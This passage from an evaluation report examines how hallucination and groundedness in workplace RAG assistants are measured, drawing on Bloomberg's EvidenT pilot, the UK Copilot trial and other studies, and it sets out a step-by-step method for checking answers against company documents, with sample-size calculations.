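Kabra and colleagues tested EvidenT on about 500 queries from the pilot. They used two open-weight models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, because privacy rules limited what they could do with commercial models. For comparison, they gave the models a plain prompt that asked for citations and a stricter one that required a citation after every sentence.

| Method | Answers with an invented link, smaller model | Answers with an invented link, larger model | Answers citing an expert-chosen document, smaller model | Answers citing an expert-chosen document, larger model |
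|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 31% | 18% | 52% | 73% |
| Citation after every sentence | 54% | 23% | 47% | 71% |
| EvidenT | 0% | 0% | 77% | 93% |

The margins of error are about four points or less, so chance can't explain the improvements. The abstract reports an average gain of 29%, but this matches only the larger model's relative gain over the two prompts, while the smaller model's was about 56%. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably invent fewer links under any of the three methods.

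The stricter prompt made the smaller model much worse. HalluHard left open whether requiring citations causes errors of its own, and this result suggests that it can, at least with a weak model.

The 0% scores are less impressive than they look, because a few lines of code could bring the plain prompt to 0% too by deleting every link that isn't among the retrieved documents. Kabra and colleagues don't include that comparison. The rise in answers that cite an expert-chosen document is more informative, because deleting bad links would not produce it.

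### What Bloomberg counted

Kabra and colleagues call the first measure "hallucination" and the second "groundedness", but both words have unusually narrow meanings here. An answer contains a hallucination only if it cites a link outside the retrieved set. It is grounded if at least one of its links leads to a document that subject experts had chosen as sufficient to answer the question. Suppose the experts chose the current leave policy, and every link below is in the retrieved set unless the table says otherwise:

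| Answer | "Hallucination" | "Grounded" | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| "5 days", citing the current policy | No | Yes | Yes |
| "10 days", citing the current policy | No | Yes | No |
| "10 days", citing the superseded policy | No | No | No |
| "5 days", citing a staff newsletter that gives the new rule | No | No | Yes |
| "5 days", citing the current policy and an invented link | Yes | Yes | Yes |

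The second answer gets the best possible marks although it is false and its source contradicts it. TREC's assessors, who read the cited passages, would have caught this. So EvidenT's 93% doesn't mean 93% of its answers were faithful, and its 0% doesn't mean it never made anything up.

The groundedness score can also be too low, as in the fourth row. The same information often appears in several places, so experts listed enough documents to support an answer rather than every document that could. But the third row shows an advantage over faithfulness scores. If the experts list the policy in force, an answer that cites only the old one fails.

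Kabra and colleagues argue that using an LLM judge to check every passage would be too slow and expensive for a live assistant. That is a good reason to leave the judge out of the product, but speed matters little when scoring 500 saved answers. Their appendix includes a prompt for asking a model whether a source supports a statement, but they report no results from it.

The closest thing to a content check is a count of shared wording. With the larger model, 98% of the ten-word sequences in EvidenT's output also appear in the cited documents, compared with 32% for the plain prompt. This shows that EvidenT mostly copies, but the other 68% of the plain prompt's sequences may still be supported, because a faithful paraphrase also shares few long sequences with its source. The comparison may also favor EvidenT because its output here seems to include the extracted passages, which had already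 passed a similar test.

### Human judgments and five months of use

The most useful figures about the documents themselves come from the matching step. The smaller model attached the wrong link in 24% of cases and the larger one in 13.5%, before the software corrected the links. The figures for passages with some invented text are harder to interpret because, for the larger model, one table gives 10.7% before filtering and 0.6% after, while another gives only 0.6% for what appears to be the same measure.

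Two people rated the relevance of the passages extracted for 50 queries. They found 42% of the smaller model's passages and 59% of the larger model's fully relevant. The shares described as "partially relevant" are 58% and 87%. The larger model's two figures add up to more than 100%, so the second presumably includes the first. If so, 42% of the smaller model's passages and 13% of the larger model's were irrelevant, although the text came from real documents. The raters did not judge whether the final answers were true.

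Kabra and colleagues also tried an LLM judge for relevance, but its ratings correlated at only 0.3 with human ratings, which they attribute to the specialised subject matter. This result gives companies a reason to test an LLM judge before relying on it, though the researchers don't name the model they used.

Bloomberg then ran EvidenT for five months with more than 200 active users. The share of thumbs-up ratings was 28% higher, in relative terms, than with the ordinary RAG system, and users' relevance ratings rose by 19% over the period. Retention was 90%. Readers can't tell how large these gains are without the starting figures or the number of ratings. A 28% increase could mean a rise from 60% to 77%, or from 25% to 32%.

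Kabra and colleagues warn that changes in retrieval, the interface and the group of users also affect such figures. A more basic problem with using ratings to measure accuracy is that users may not know an answer is wrong when they rate it. An employee who asks about leave and gets a clear but wrong "10 days, by 30 June" with a link will probably click thumbs-up and learn of the mistake only months later.

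### The Copilot trial

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It can draw on the internet and any work files the user has permission to open. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers a trial with 1,000 licences that ran from October to December 2024. About 70% of the licences went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff.

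The department asked everyone with a licence to keep a diary for a week in November, recording each task they did with Copilot and how it went. It received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32%, and 82% of them came from volunteers. It found no difference in satisfaction between volunteers and others, but acknowledges that people who returned a diary may differ from those who didn't in ways it could not detect.

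The diaries record 1,424 uses. The most common were transcribing or summarising a meeting (234) and writing an email (167). Only 57 (4%) were searches for existing information or resources, so the trial provides little evidence about asking an assistant what a policy says.

The department also asked, "have you encountered any false or misleading information presented as fact?" Of the 300 respondents, 22% said yes, 43% said no, 11% didn't know, 22% left the question blank and 3% had not used Copilot. About a third of those who answered yes or no had noticed something false or misleading.

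Even so, 72% of all respondents were satisfied with Copilot and under 1% were dissatisfied, so at least some of those who had seen false information must have been content with the tool. This is reasonable if they caught the errors and it still saved them time, but it means that satisfaction can't be used as a measure of accuracy.

### Why noticed errors undercount errors

Employees could report a false statement in this survey only if they had something to check it against, checked it, recognised that it was wrong and remembered it when filling in the diary. The survey could therefore have missed some of Copilot's errors. For example, an employee who never checked an answer about leave against the leave policy might not have known it was false.

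Interviews with 13 users suggest that checking was uneven. Most knew that Copilot could make things up, and many regularly checked its output. But some said they might not review it thoroughly if they weren't going to share it with anyone. An employee who asks about their own leave is in that situation. Some also doubted that they could spot a hallucination. People who used Copilot only for limited tasks, such as improving the tone of an email, tended to report few problems, probably because such tasks give it less opportunity to state new facts.

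The 22% is also a share of people, not of answers. Copilot users averaged 1.14 actions per working day, so a typical user had taken about 40 by the time of the diary. If each action had an independent 0.6% chance of producing a false statement that the user noticed, about 22% of users would have noticed at least one. The real rate of false statements could be far higher, since a rate of 5% would give the same result if users noticed about one in eight. The survey doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth.

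Users can also make the opposite mistake and report a correct statement as false. Missed errors are probably much more common, though, because a fluent answer with a link gives users little reason to doubt it.

The department concludes that Copilot's outputs are mostly accurate. That may be right, but diaries and interviews can't establish it, and Microsoft publishes no scores that would help. In its Copilot documentation, Microsoft explains that LLM judges assess groundedness on prepared test sets. It also warns that responses may include information absent from their sources and that users may find mistakes hard to detect.

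### Marking the work itself

The department also ran 11 observed sessions in which staff did set tasks with or without Copilot. An analyst who didn't know which outputs involved Copilot scored them for accuracy from 1 to 5:

| Task | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Time with Copilot | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising two reports | 4.0 | 2.5 | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s |
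| Writing an email | 4.3 | 4.0 | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s |
| Analysing data in Excel | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s |
| Making a PowerPoint slide | 1.5 | 5.0 | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s |

Blind marking is a much better measure of accuracy than the diary question, because it doesn't depend on users noticing their own mistakes. But each average comes from two or three people, so one good or careless participant could reverse a result. The department rightly treats the scores as supplementary.

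Even so, the Excel result shows why users' satisfaction doesn't prove that Copilot helped them. At least 74% of the data-analysis entries in the diaries were from satisfied users, who estimated that Copilot had saved them time. In the observed sessions, Copilot users worked more slowly than the others and made more mistakes. The tasks and people were different, so this doesn't prove that the diary-keepers were wrong.

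### Editing the documents

Office assistants also edit documents, and their errors can end up in the index used for other answers. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested this at Microsoft Research with real documents from 52 fields and reversible edits. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them again. The result should match the original, so nobody has to write a gold answer. After 20 such edits, the three best of 19 models had degraded the documents by an average of 25%, measured by software that compares content rather than wording. Most of the damage came from a few severe errors. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the models preserved almost perfectly. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research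 on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes the study as a stress test with no human checks between edits, whereas real products can add checks to limit the damage. The 25% is not an estimate of how much Copilot damages files in normal use. A company that lets an assistant edit its policies should still keep the originals and compare versions before the new ones enter the index.

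### Checking answers against the documents

Few organisations have published detailed checks of the answers from an assistant in use against their source documents. The documents are usually confidential, and a company that finds many errors has little reason to publicise them. Some evaluations of company assistants rely on an LLM judge instead. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026), for example, uses one to score replies in technical support cases on eight measures. These can reveal faults that a general faithfulness score would miss, such as giving troubleshooting steps in the wrong order, but the reliability of the scores depends on the judge.

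*Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems* (Martinon, Lorenzo de Brionne and colleagues, 2025), a French study, comes closest to a claim-by-claim check. The researchers tested Alban, a GPT-4-based assistant with more than 50 active users, which an investment fund uses to examine companies it may buy. They loaded 300 documents from one such company and asked Alban each of 121 questions 20 times, because its answers varied. Business experts helped write the questions, which were therefore not a sample of what users really ask.

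People then checked 420 sentences against the sources that Alban cited. A second annotator reviewed the first one's labels, and a third settled remaining disagreements. A sentence failed if any part of it did not follow from the sources. In one example, Alban gave an average activity rate of 66.5% for 2019. That figure was in the source, but for 2017, so a check that looked only for the number would have missed the error.

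Depending on the subject, 12% to 20% of the sentences were unsupported, and almost every answer contained at least one. Yet in 99% of sentences, every source identifier was valid, so nearly all of the unsupported sentences would have counted as free of hallucination by Bloomberg's definition. These figures probably understate the problem slightly, because polite filler and vague remarks counted as supported.

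Martinon and colleagues considered checking individual claims but checked whole sentences instead, because people found claims extremely laborious to extract and language models missed about half of them. HalluHard's program later extracted claims well, so a newer model may make claim-level checks practical. Their study tests only whether answers are faithful to the cited sources, so it would not detect an outdated source. They also did not check for incomplete answers, because that requires deep knowledge of the business.

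Hoping to reduce the amount people had to read, the researchers had GPT-4o label more than 10,000 sentences and combined its labels with the human ones using prediction-powered inference, the method behind ARES. But GPT-4o agreed with people on only 79% to 88% of sentences, not much more than the 67% to 82% expected by chance. In finance, its labels made 140 human labels as informative as 156, and in IT they added almost nothing.

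A better judge would help more. In a simulation based on the finance results, 140 human labels alone gave a margin of error of 7 points. Adding a judge that agreed with people 93% of the time reduced the margin to 4 points, the same margin as 375 human labels alone would give. Martinon and colleagues caution that writing a good enough prompt for such a judge can take longer than another round of human labelling.

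## How the methods compare, and what they say about a workplace assistant

Martinon and colleagues tested an investment fund's assistant. About 1% of its sentences had an invalid source identifier, and nearly 100% of its answers had an unsupported sentence, so its error rate depends on which we count. The methods in this table also differ in what they score and what they compare it with. Natural errors are mistakes a model made while trying to answer properly.

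| Method | Unit scored | Compared with | Who judges | Retrieval tested? | Natural errors? | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (main part) | Answer | Right answer and source text | Nobody; labels come from the instructions | No | No, ChatGPT wrote them to order | Not covered |
| RAGTruth | Span, answer | Supplied passages or data | People | No | Yes | Nothing to mark |
| TRIVIA+ | Sentence, answer | Supplied text | People | No | Yes, on questions a model seemed to fail | Nothing to mark |
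| Vectara's leaderboard | Summary | One article | Small detector | No | Yes | Left out of the rate |
| FACTS Grounding | Answer | One document | LLM judges | No | Yes | Can fail as evasive |
| RAGAS faithfulness | Claim | Retrieved passages | LLM judge | No | Depends on the test set | Undefined (0 ÷ 0) |
| RAGChecker | Claim | Gold answer and passages | LLM judge | Yes | Depends on the test set | Zero recall |
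| TREC RAG track | Nugget, cited sentence | List of facts; cited passage | People, then LLM judges | For some teams | Yes | Earns no nuggets |
| HalluHard | Cited claim; whole answer in coding | Cited source; web search in coding | LLM judge | Only with search on | Yes, on hard questions | No claim to check |
| Audit of legal tools | Answer | Law in force | Legal experts | Yes | Yes, partly on trick questions | Usually "incomplete" |
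| EnterpriseRAG-Bench | Answer, required fact | Gold answer | LLM judge | Yes | Yes, over invented documents | Zero, unless no answer exists |
| Bloomberg's pilot | Links in an answer | Retrieved set; experts' list | Software | Partly | Yes | No invented link, but not "grounded" |
| UK Copilot trial | Person | Whatever the user knew or checked | Users | Not separately | Yes | Not recorded |

The six methods at the top of the table all leave out retrieval, although it seems to have caused most of the failures in the simulated company, Redwood.

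Scoring every abstention as a failure can hide a large improvement. In a small side experiment, Shams added controls that made an assistant decline when its evidence was missing, outdated or forbidden. If every abstention counts as a failure, the assistant succeeded in 25 of 72 cases without the controls and 24 with them. If justified abstentions count as successes, it succeeded in 36 cases without the controls and all 72 with them.

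Accuracy alone can also make very different models look the same. In *The RAT*, von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) gave three small open-weight models the same retrieved passages for questions that people had typed into Google. All three answered about 24% correctly. But Apertus either answered correctly from the right documents or abstained when it didn't have them in only 16% of cases, compared with 41% for Gemma 3 and 50% for Qwen3.5.

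### The leave answer under five rules

The answer "10 days, by 30 June, with HR approval" has two faults: it is based on an outdated policy, and it includes an invented condition. The table adds two variants with one fault each, to show which fault each rule detects. The last answer is based on the current policy and the other two on the outdated one.

| Rule | "10 days, by 30 June, with HR approval" | "10 days, by 30 June" | "5 days, by 31 March, with HR approval" |
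|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims the passages support (RAGAS) | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Share of claims the passages don't contradict (DeepEval) | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| One unsupported claim fails the answer (FACTS Grounding) | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Agreement with a current gold answer (EnterpriseRAG-Bench) | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| Every link is in the retrieved set (Bloomberg) | Passes | Passes | Passes |

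The support score detects the invented approval but not the old policy, so an answer that makes an employee lose five days of leave gets the same score as one that only prompts a needless email to HR. The contradiction rule misses both faults, because neither version of the policy mentions HR approval. The one-error rule appears to reach the right verdict when it fails the original answer, but it does so only because of the words "with HR approval". Without them, the answer passes even though it is still wrong about both the days and the deadline.

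The gold answer catches the old policy but not the invented approval. The link check catches neither, because the assistant cited a real document.

Combining the support score with the gold answer distinguishes all three replies. To find both faults, a company has to compare each answer with the text the assistant retrieved and with the document currently in force.

### Do public rankings carry over to private documents?

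No published study appears to have measured whether the model that leads a public test also makes the fewest errors on a company's own files, so companies choosing a model have only indirect evidence. Such a study would need to run ten or more models on both the public test and the same private documents, with people checking the answers about the private documents.

Several papers compare the rankings that different tests produce. *SSP-Bench* (2026) covers hallucination in answers from memory, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) covers cybersecurity, *Benchmark^2* (2026) covers mathematics and other fields, and *TRUEBench* (2025) covers office assistant work.

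| Rankings compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Hallucination from memory: fixed tests and a dynamic one | tau 0.57 |
| Rating software vulnerabilities: two benchmarks | tau 0.29 |
| Identifying attackers: two benchmarks | tau 0.24 |
| Mathematics: several benchmarks | tau about 0.6 to 0.99 |
| Office tasks, and two tests of expert knowledge and reasoning | rank correlation above 0.9 |
| Office tasks, and users' votes in Chatbot Arena | rank correlation 0.74 |

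A tau of 0.57 means that the two hallucination rankings order about one in five pairs of models differently. The top four models kept their places, but the average model moved by 3.5 places and one moved by nine. The mathematics tests probably agree more closely because a mathematics problem has the same answer whoever marks it. The cybersecurity benchmarks differ in how they extract and score answers, as do the hallucination tests.

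The office-task result is the most encouraging because it suggests that general ability carries over to different work. But it covers up to 31 models, and if they range from weak to strong, almost any test will put them in roughly the right order. A buyer usually chooses among a few models near the top, where rankings are less stable. In one RAG competition, the top 20 teams changed places substantially once the organisers revealed scores on a hidden part of the same test (*KohakuRAG* (2026)).

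Rankings can also change when only the scoring rule changes. In *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* (2025), Google's Gemini models were the most faithful to the reference text, and Anthropic's Claude models gave the most relevant answers. An open-source model scored well for relevance despite being the least faithful. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) used simulated documents and found that DeepSeek-V3, with a long context, scored 88.3% for finding and reading the right document but had a fabrication rate of 30.4% on questions about things that did not exist. Whether it suits a company depends on how often employees ask about rules that don't exist.

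### Evidence from organisations' own documents

van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, come closer to a company's situation. Two of their four collections belong to the software company Pega and have real questions that people put to its internal assistants. The researchers had GPT-4o write a second set of questions from each collection, then checked whether both sets ranked RAG systems in the same order.

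For four retrieval settings, the rankings mostly agreed, with an average tau of 0.84 under BLEU, a formula that scores answers by their word overlap with a reference answer. For the choice of language model, agreement was low and sometimes negative, so the generated questions could favour the wrong model.

These comparisons are small, and with only four systems, swapping one pair lowers tau by 0.33. The reference answers for Pega's collections were also edited from its assistants' own answers, which may favour the model behind those assistants. Still, if new questions about the same documents can't rank models reliably, a public test that uses different documents as well is unlikely to do much better.

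Testing with real questions also reveals weaknesses in retrieval that generated questions don't. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, tested the search behind a chatbot at a Warsaw university faculty. They used 1,851 questions that Google's NotebookLM had generated from the faculty's documents, and 322 that students said they had recently needed answered. A student's question could be as short as "Timetable?", whereas a generated one might ask what administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester.

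| | Generated questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| No single page answers the question | 0% | 49% |
| Right page in the top five results, embedding search | 82% to 85% | 53% to 55% |
| Right page in the top five results, embedding and keyword search combined | 90% | 53% |

The search results cover only questions with a known source page. The combined search did best on the generated questions but had no advantage on the students' questions, and it took up to eight times as long. Returning the five most requested pages for every question would have scored 54.5% on the students' questions, level with the best search. The students wrote their questions for a survey, so they may have been terser than they would be with a chatbot. Kucia and Gawlik tested only retrieval, not answers.

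Vector search did poorly on Redwood, and Sun and colleagues concluded that success on public benchmarks doesn't necessarily transfer to company documents. The inference is reasonable, but they did not measure a correlation. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) argues that leaderboards should be judged by predictive validity, meaning how well a ranking on one set of tasks predicts the ranking on another. It acknowledges that parts of its proposal are untested.

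For now, a company can use a public ranking to draw up a shortlist of models, but not to predict which of them will do best on its documents or how often any of them will be wrong.

### A document-based assessment, step by step

To find out, a company can check a sample of its assistant's answers against its own documents.

1. **Sample real questions.** Draw them at random from the assistant's log, over a period long enough to include seasonal subjects such as year-end leave. Keep the original wording, including fragments. Record the employee's country, contract type and department, because identical words can need different answers. Shams's collection had one such query, which appeared in both the returns department's tasks and the legal department's. Before launch, when there is no log, ask staff what they recently needed to know.

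2. **Freeze the documents and access rights.** Save a copy of the index and run each question with the permissions of the employee who asked it. Keep the answer, the retrieved passages, the prompt and the version of the model. If answers vary, repeated runs help to diagnose single questions. Martinon and colleagues found that accuracy per question settled only after about 20 runs. For an overall error rate, however, new questions are a better use of the readers' time than repeats.

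3. **Find the document in force.** The person responsible for the policy should do this before seeing the assistant's answer, and write "none" if no document answers the question. Let readers propose replacements as they work, because, as Sun and colleagues point out, checking a newly proposed document is easier than proving that no better one exists.

4. **Split the answer into claims.** Keep conditions and negations with the claim they qualify. A model can do the splitting if people check for omissions. If that proves too slow, check whole sentences.

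5. **Label each claim.** Compare it with both the retrieved passages and the document in force. The labels are *supported*, *contradicted*, *absent* (no document mentions it) and *outdated* (an older version supports it but the current one does not). The first three are close to the labels that Chen and colleagues used for TRIVIA+. Note missing facts that the employee needed, and whether each abstention was justified.

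6. **Rate the harm.** A simple scale is enough, such as none, minor inconvenience, loss of money or time off, and legal or safety risk. Needless abstentions should count too, but normally for less than false answers.

7. **Have two people label independently.** A third settles disagreements. Showing the second person the first one's labels would be faster but could sway the result. Publish the agreement rate from before the disputes were settled, since it shows how clear the instructions were.

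8. **Trace each fault.** If the document in force is missing from the index, the fault lies in document management. If it is in the index but the needed passage didn't reach the model, the retriever failed. If the model had the passage and still got the claim wrong, the fault lies in generation. An invented claim is also a generation fault, even if retrieval failed as well. In doubtful cases, put the right passage in the context and ask again.

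For the original leave answer, the completed record would be:

| Claim | Retrieved passage | Policy in force | Label | Harm | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "10 days" | Supports it | Says 5 days | Outdated | Loss of time off | Retrieval; old policy left in the index |
| "By 30 June" | Supports it | Says 31 March | Outdated | Loss of time off | Retrieval; old policy left in the index |
| "With HR approval" | Doesn't mention it | Doesn't mention it | Absent | Minor inconvenience | Generation |

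To trace a fault, it is more useful to check whether the retriever found the right passage than whether it found the right document. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) studied an assistant at the telecoms company Orange and found a correlation of 0.35 between human ratings of the answers and the share of the needed words that the retriever found. The correlation was only 0.05 when any passage from the right document counted as a success.

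Orange's raters scored answers from 1 to 5, giving a needless "I don't know" a 3 and a factually incorrect answer a 2. Ranking an abstention above an error suits questions about leave policy, because an employee who gets no answer can still ask HR.

### How many answers to check

For an error rate *p* measured on *n* randomly chosen answers, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

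With 500 answers and an error rate of 10%, the margin of error is 2.6 points either way, so the true rate is probably between 7.4% and 12.6%. With 100 answers the margin is 5.9 points, and with 1,000 it is 1.9. A pilot of 100 answers is enough to test the labelling instructions and find common faults, while 500 gives a usable baseline.

Comparing two systems takes far more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each system needs about

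7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)² answers.

| True error rates | Answers needed per system |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | about 200 |
| 10% and 5% | about 430 |
| 10% and 8% | about 3,200 |
| 10% and 9% | about 13,500 |

Few companies can label 3,200 answers from each system. Giving both systems the same questions reduces the number needed if they tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose both fail on 6% of questions, only the older system fails on another 4%, and only the newer one fails on another 2%. Their error rates are still 10% and 8%, but about 1,200 shared questions are enough to detect the difference.

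Claims from the same answer aren't independent evidence, because one wrong document can make all of them false. If 500 answers contain five claims each and the correlation between errors in the same answer is 0.2, the 2,500 claims provide only about as much evidence as 1,400 independent ones.

A sample of 500 answers gives only a rough estimate of how often rare but serious errors occur. Five harmful answers in the sample would suggest a rate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%. Kabra and colleagues found no invented links in about 500 of EvidenT's answers, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. A company can sample more heavily from high-risk subjects such as dismissal or safety, as long as it reports those results separately or weights them by each subject's real share of questions when it calculates the overall rate.

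### Adding an LLM judge

An LLM judge can label thousands more answers, and prediction-powered inference, which ARES also uses, can combine its labels with the human ones. The benefit depends on how often the judge agrees with people. Suppose that people label 500 answers and find errors in 10%, and that a judge labels another 5,000, with as many missed errors as false alarms:

| Judge disagrees with people on | Margin of error | Equivalent number of human labels |
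|---|---|---|
| No judge | 2.6 points | 500 |
| 10% of answers | 2.4 points | about 610 |
| 5% of answers | 1.9 points | about 950 |
| 2% of answers | 1.4 points | about 1,780 |

The calculation gives the judge's labels less weight when they are less accurate, as Martinon and colleagues did. If the labels had full weight, a judge that disagreed on 10% of answers would widen the margin to 2.9 points, and the company would do better to ignore the judge.

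Results from a real judge are no more encouraging. Von Däniken and colleagues combined 200 human-labelled examples with 5,000 labelled by GPT-4o-mini. The 95% interval for the share of cases in which Apertus behaved properly narrowed from 9.4 points to 8.0. About 75 more human-labelled examples would have had the same effect. The judge was too lenient, passing 43% of Apertus's wrong answers.

Choosing carefully what people label may save more time. Software can usually count abstentions, so people are left to judge whether the retriever found everything the model needed and whether the answer was right. Von Däniken and colleagues calculated that, for estimating how often Qwen3.5 behaved properly, the retrieval label alone gave 66% of the information that both labels gave together, and the answer label alone gave 29%. But people have to label the answers to estimate how many are right, which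 is the figure that matters most to employees.

A company should check that an automatic score tracks human ratings on its own documents before trusting that score. Brabant compared scores from four software libraries with two people's ratings of Orange's answers to 96 questions. The faithfulness scores correlated weakly with the ratings, while RAGChecker's comparisons with a gold answer correlated strongly. But he tested only one assistant, so a score that only reflected how easy each question was would also have correlated with the ratings. He recommends testing at least two systems.

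Any published figure should come with the judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a margin of error that accounts for sampling error in both the answers being tested and the human labels used to calibrate the judge. A judge's errors can differ from model to model, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two models perform almost equally well, even a small bias that remains after correction can make the worse one score higher. A company that compares two models therefore needs human labels for answers from both.

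A judge can also help people find errors they missed, as it did with RAGTruth. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), people reviewed cases from two collections of summaries where the original labels conflicted with those of GPT or Gemini. They decided that 83% of the disputed cases in one collection and 73% in the other contained a hallucination. Somebody should also re-read a random sample of the answers on which people and models agreed, since both may have made the same mistakes.

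### Privacy, time and reproducibility

Employees' questions can reveal illnesses, pay disputes or plans to resign. Removing names helps, but the details that determine the right answer, such as country and contract type, can still identify someone in a small office. The people who label answers also need permission to read the documents the answers are based on. Privacy rules may prevent a company from sending this material to an outside judge, as they limited Bloomberg's use of commercial models.

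Expert time is likely to be the largest cost. If two people each spend 15 minutes checking every answer, 500 answers take 250 hours, plus any time spent resolving disagreements. Distinguishing a 10% error rate from 8% would take 3,200 hours with 3,200 answers from each of two systems, or 1,200 hours if both systems answer the same 1,200 questions. Most companies should therefore look for large differences and fix the common faults first. They also need to keep checking, because a new model, a new retriever or a reorganised archive can change the error rate.

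Outsiders normally can't repeat the assessment, so they have to trust the company's account of it. Some researchers have partly solved this. Orange kept its questions and documents private, but Brabant released the raw scores and his analysis code. Martinon and colleagues published their questions, answers, sources and labels after replacing names, shifting dates and changing every number. Readers can check those labels, though the altered numbers may make some calculations in the documents inconsistent.

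A company could also publish how its ranking of several models compares with a public test's ranking of the same models. That would reveal nothing from its files, and results from even a few dozen companies would begin to show how well public rankings predict accuracy on private documents.
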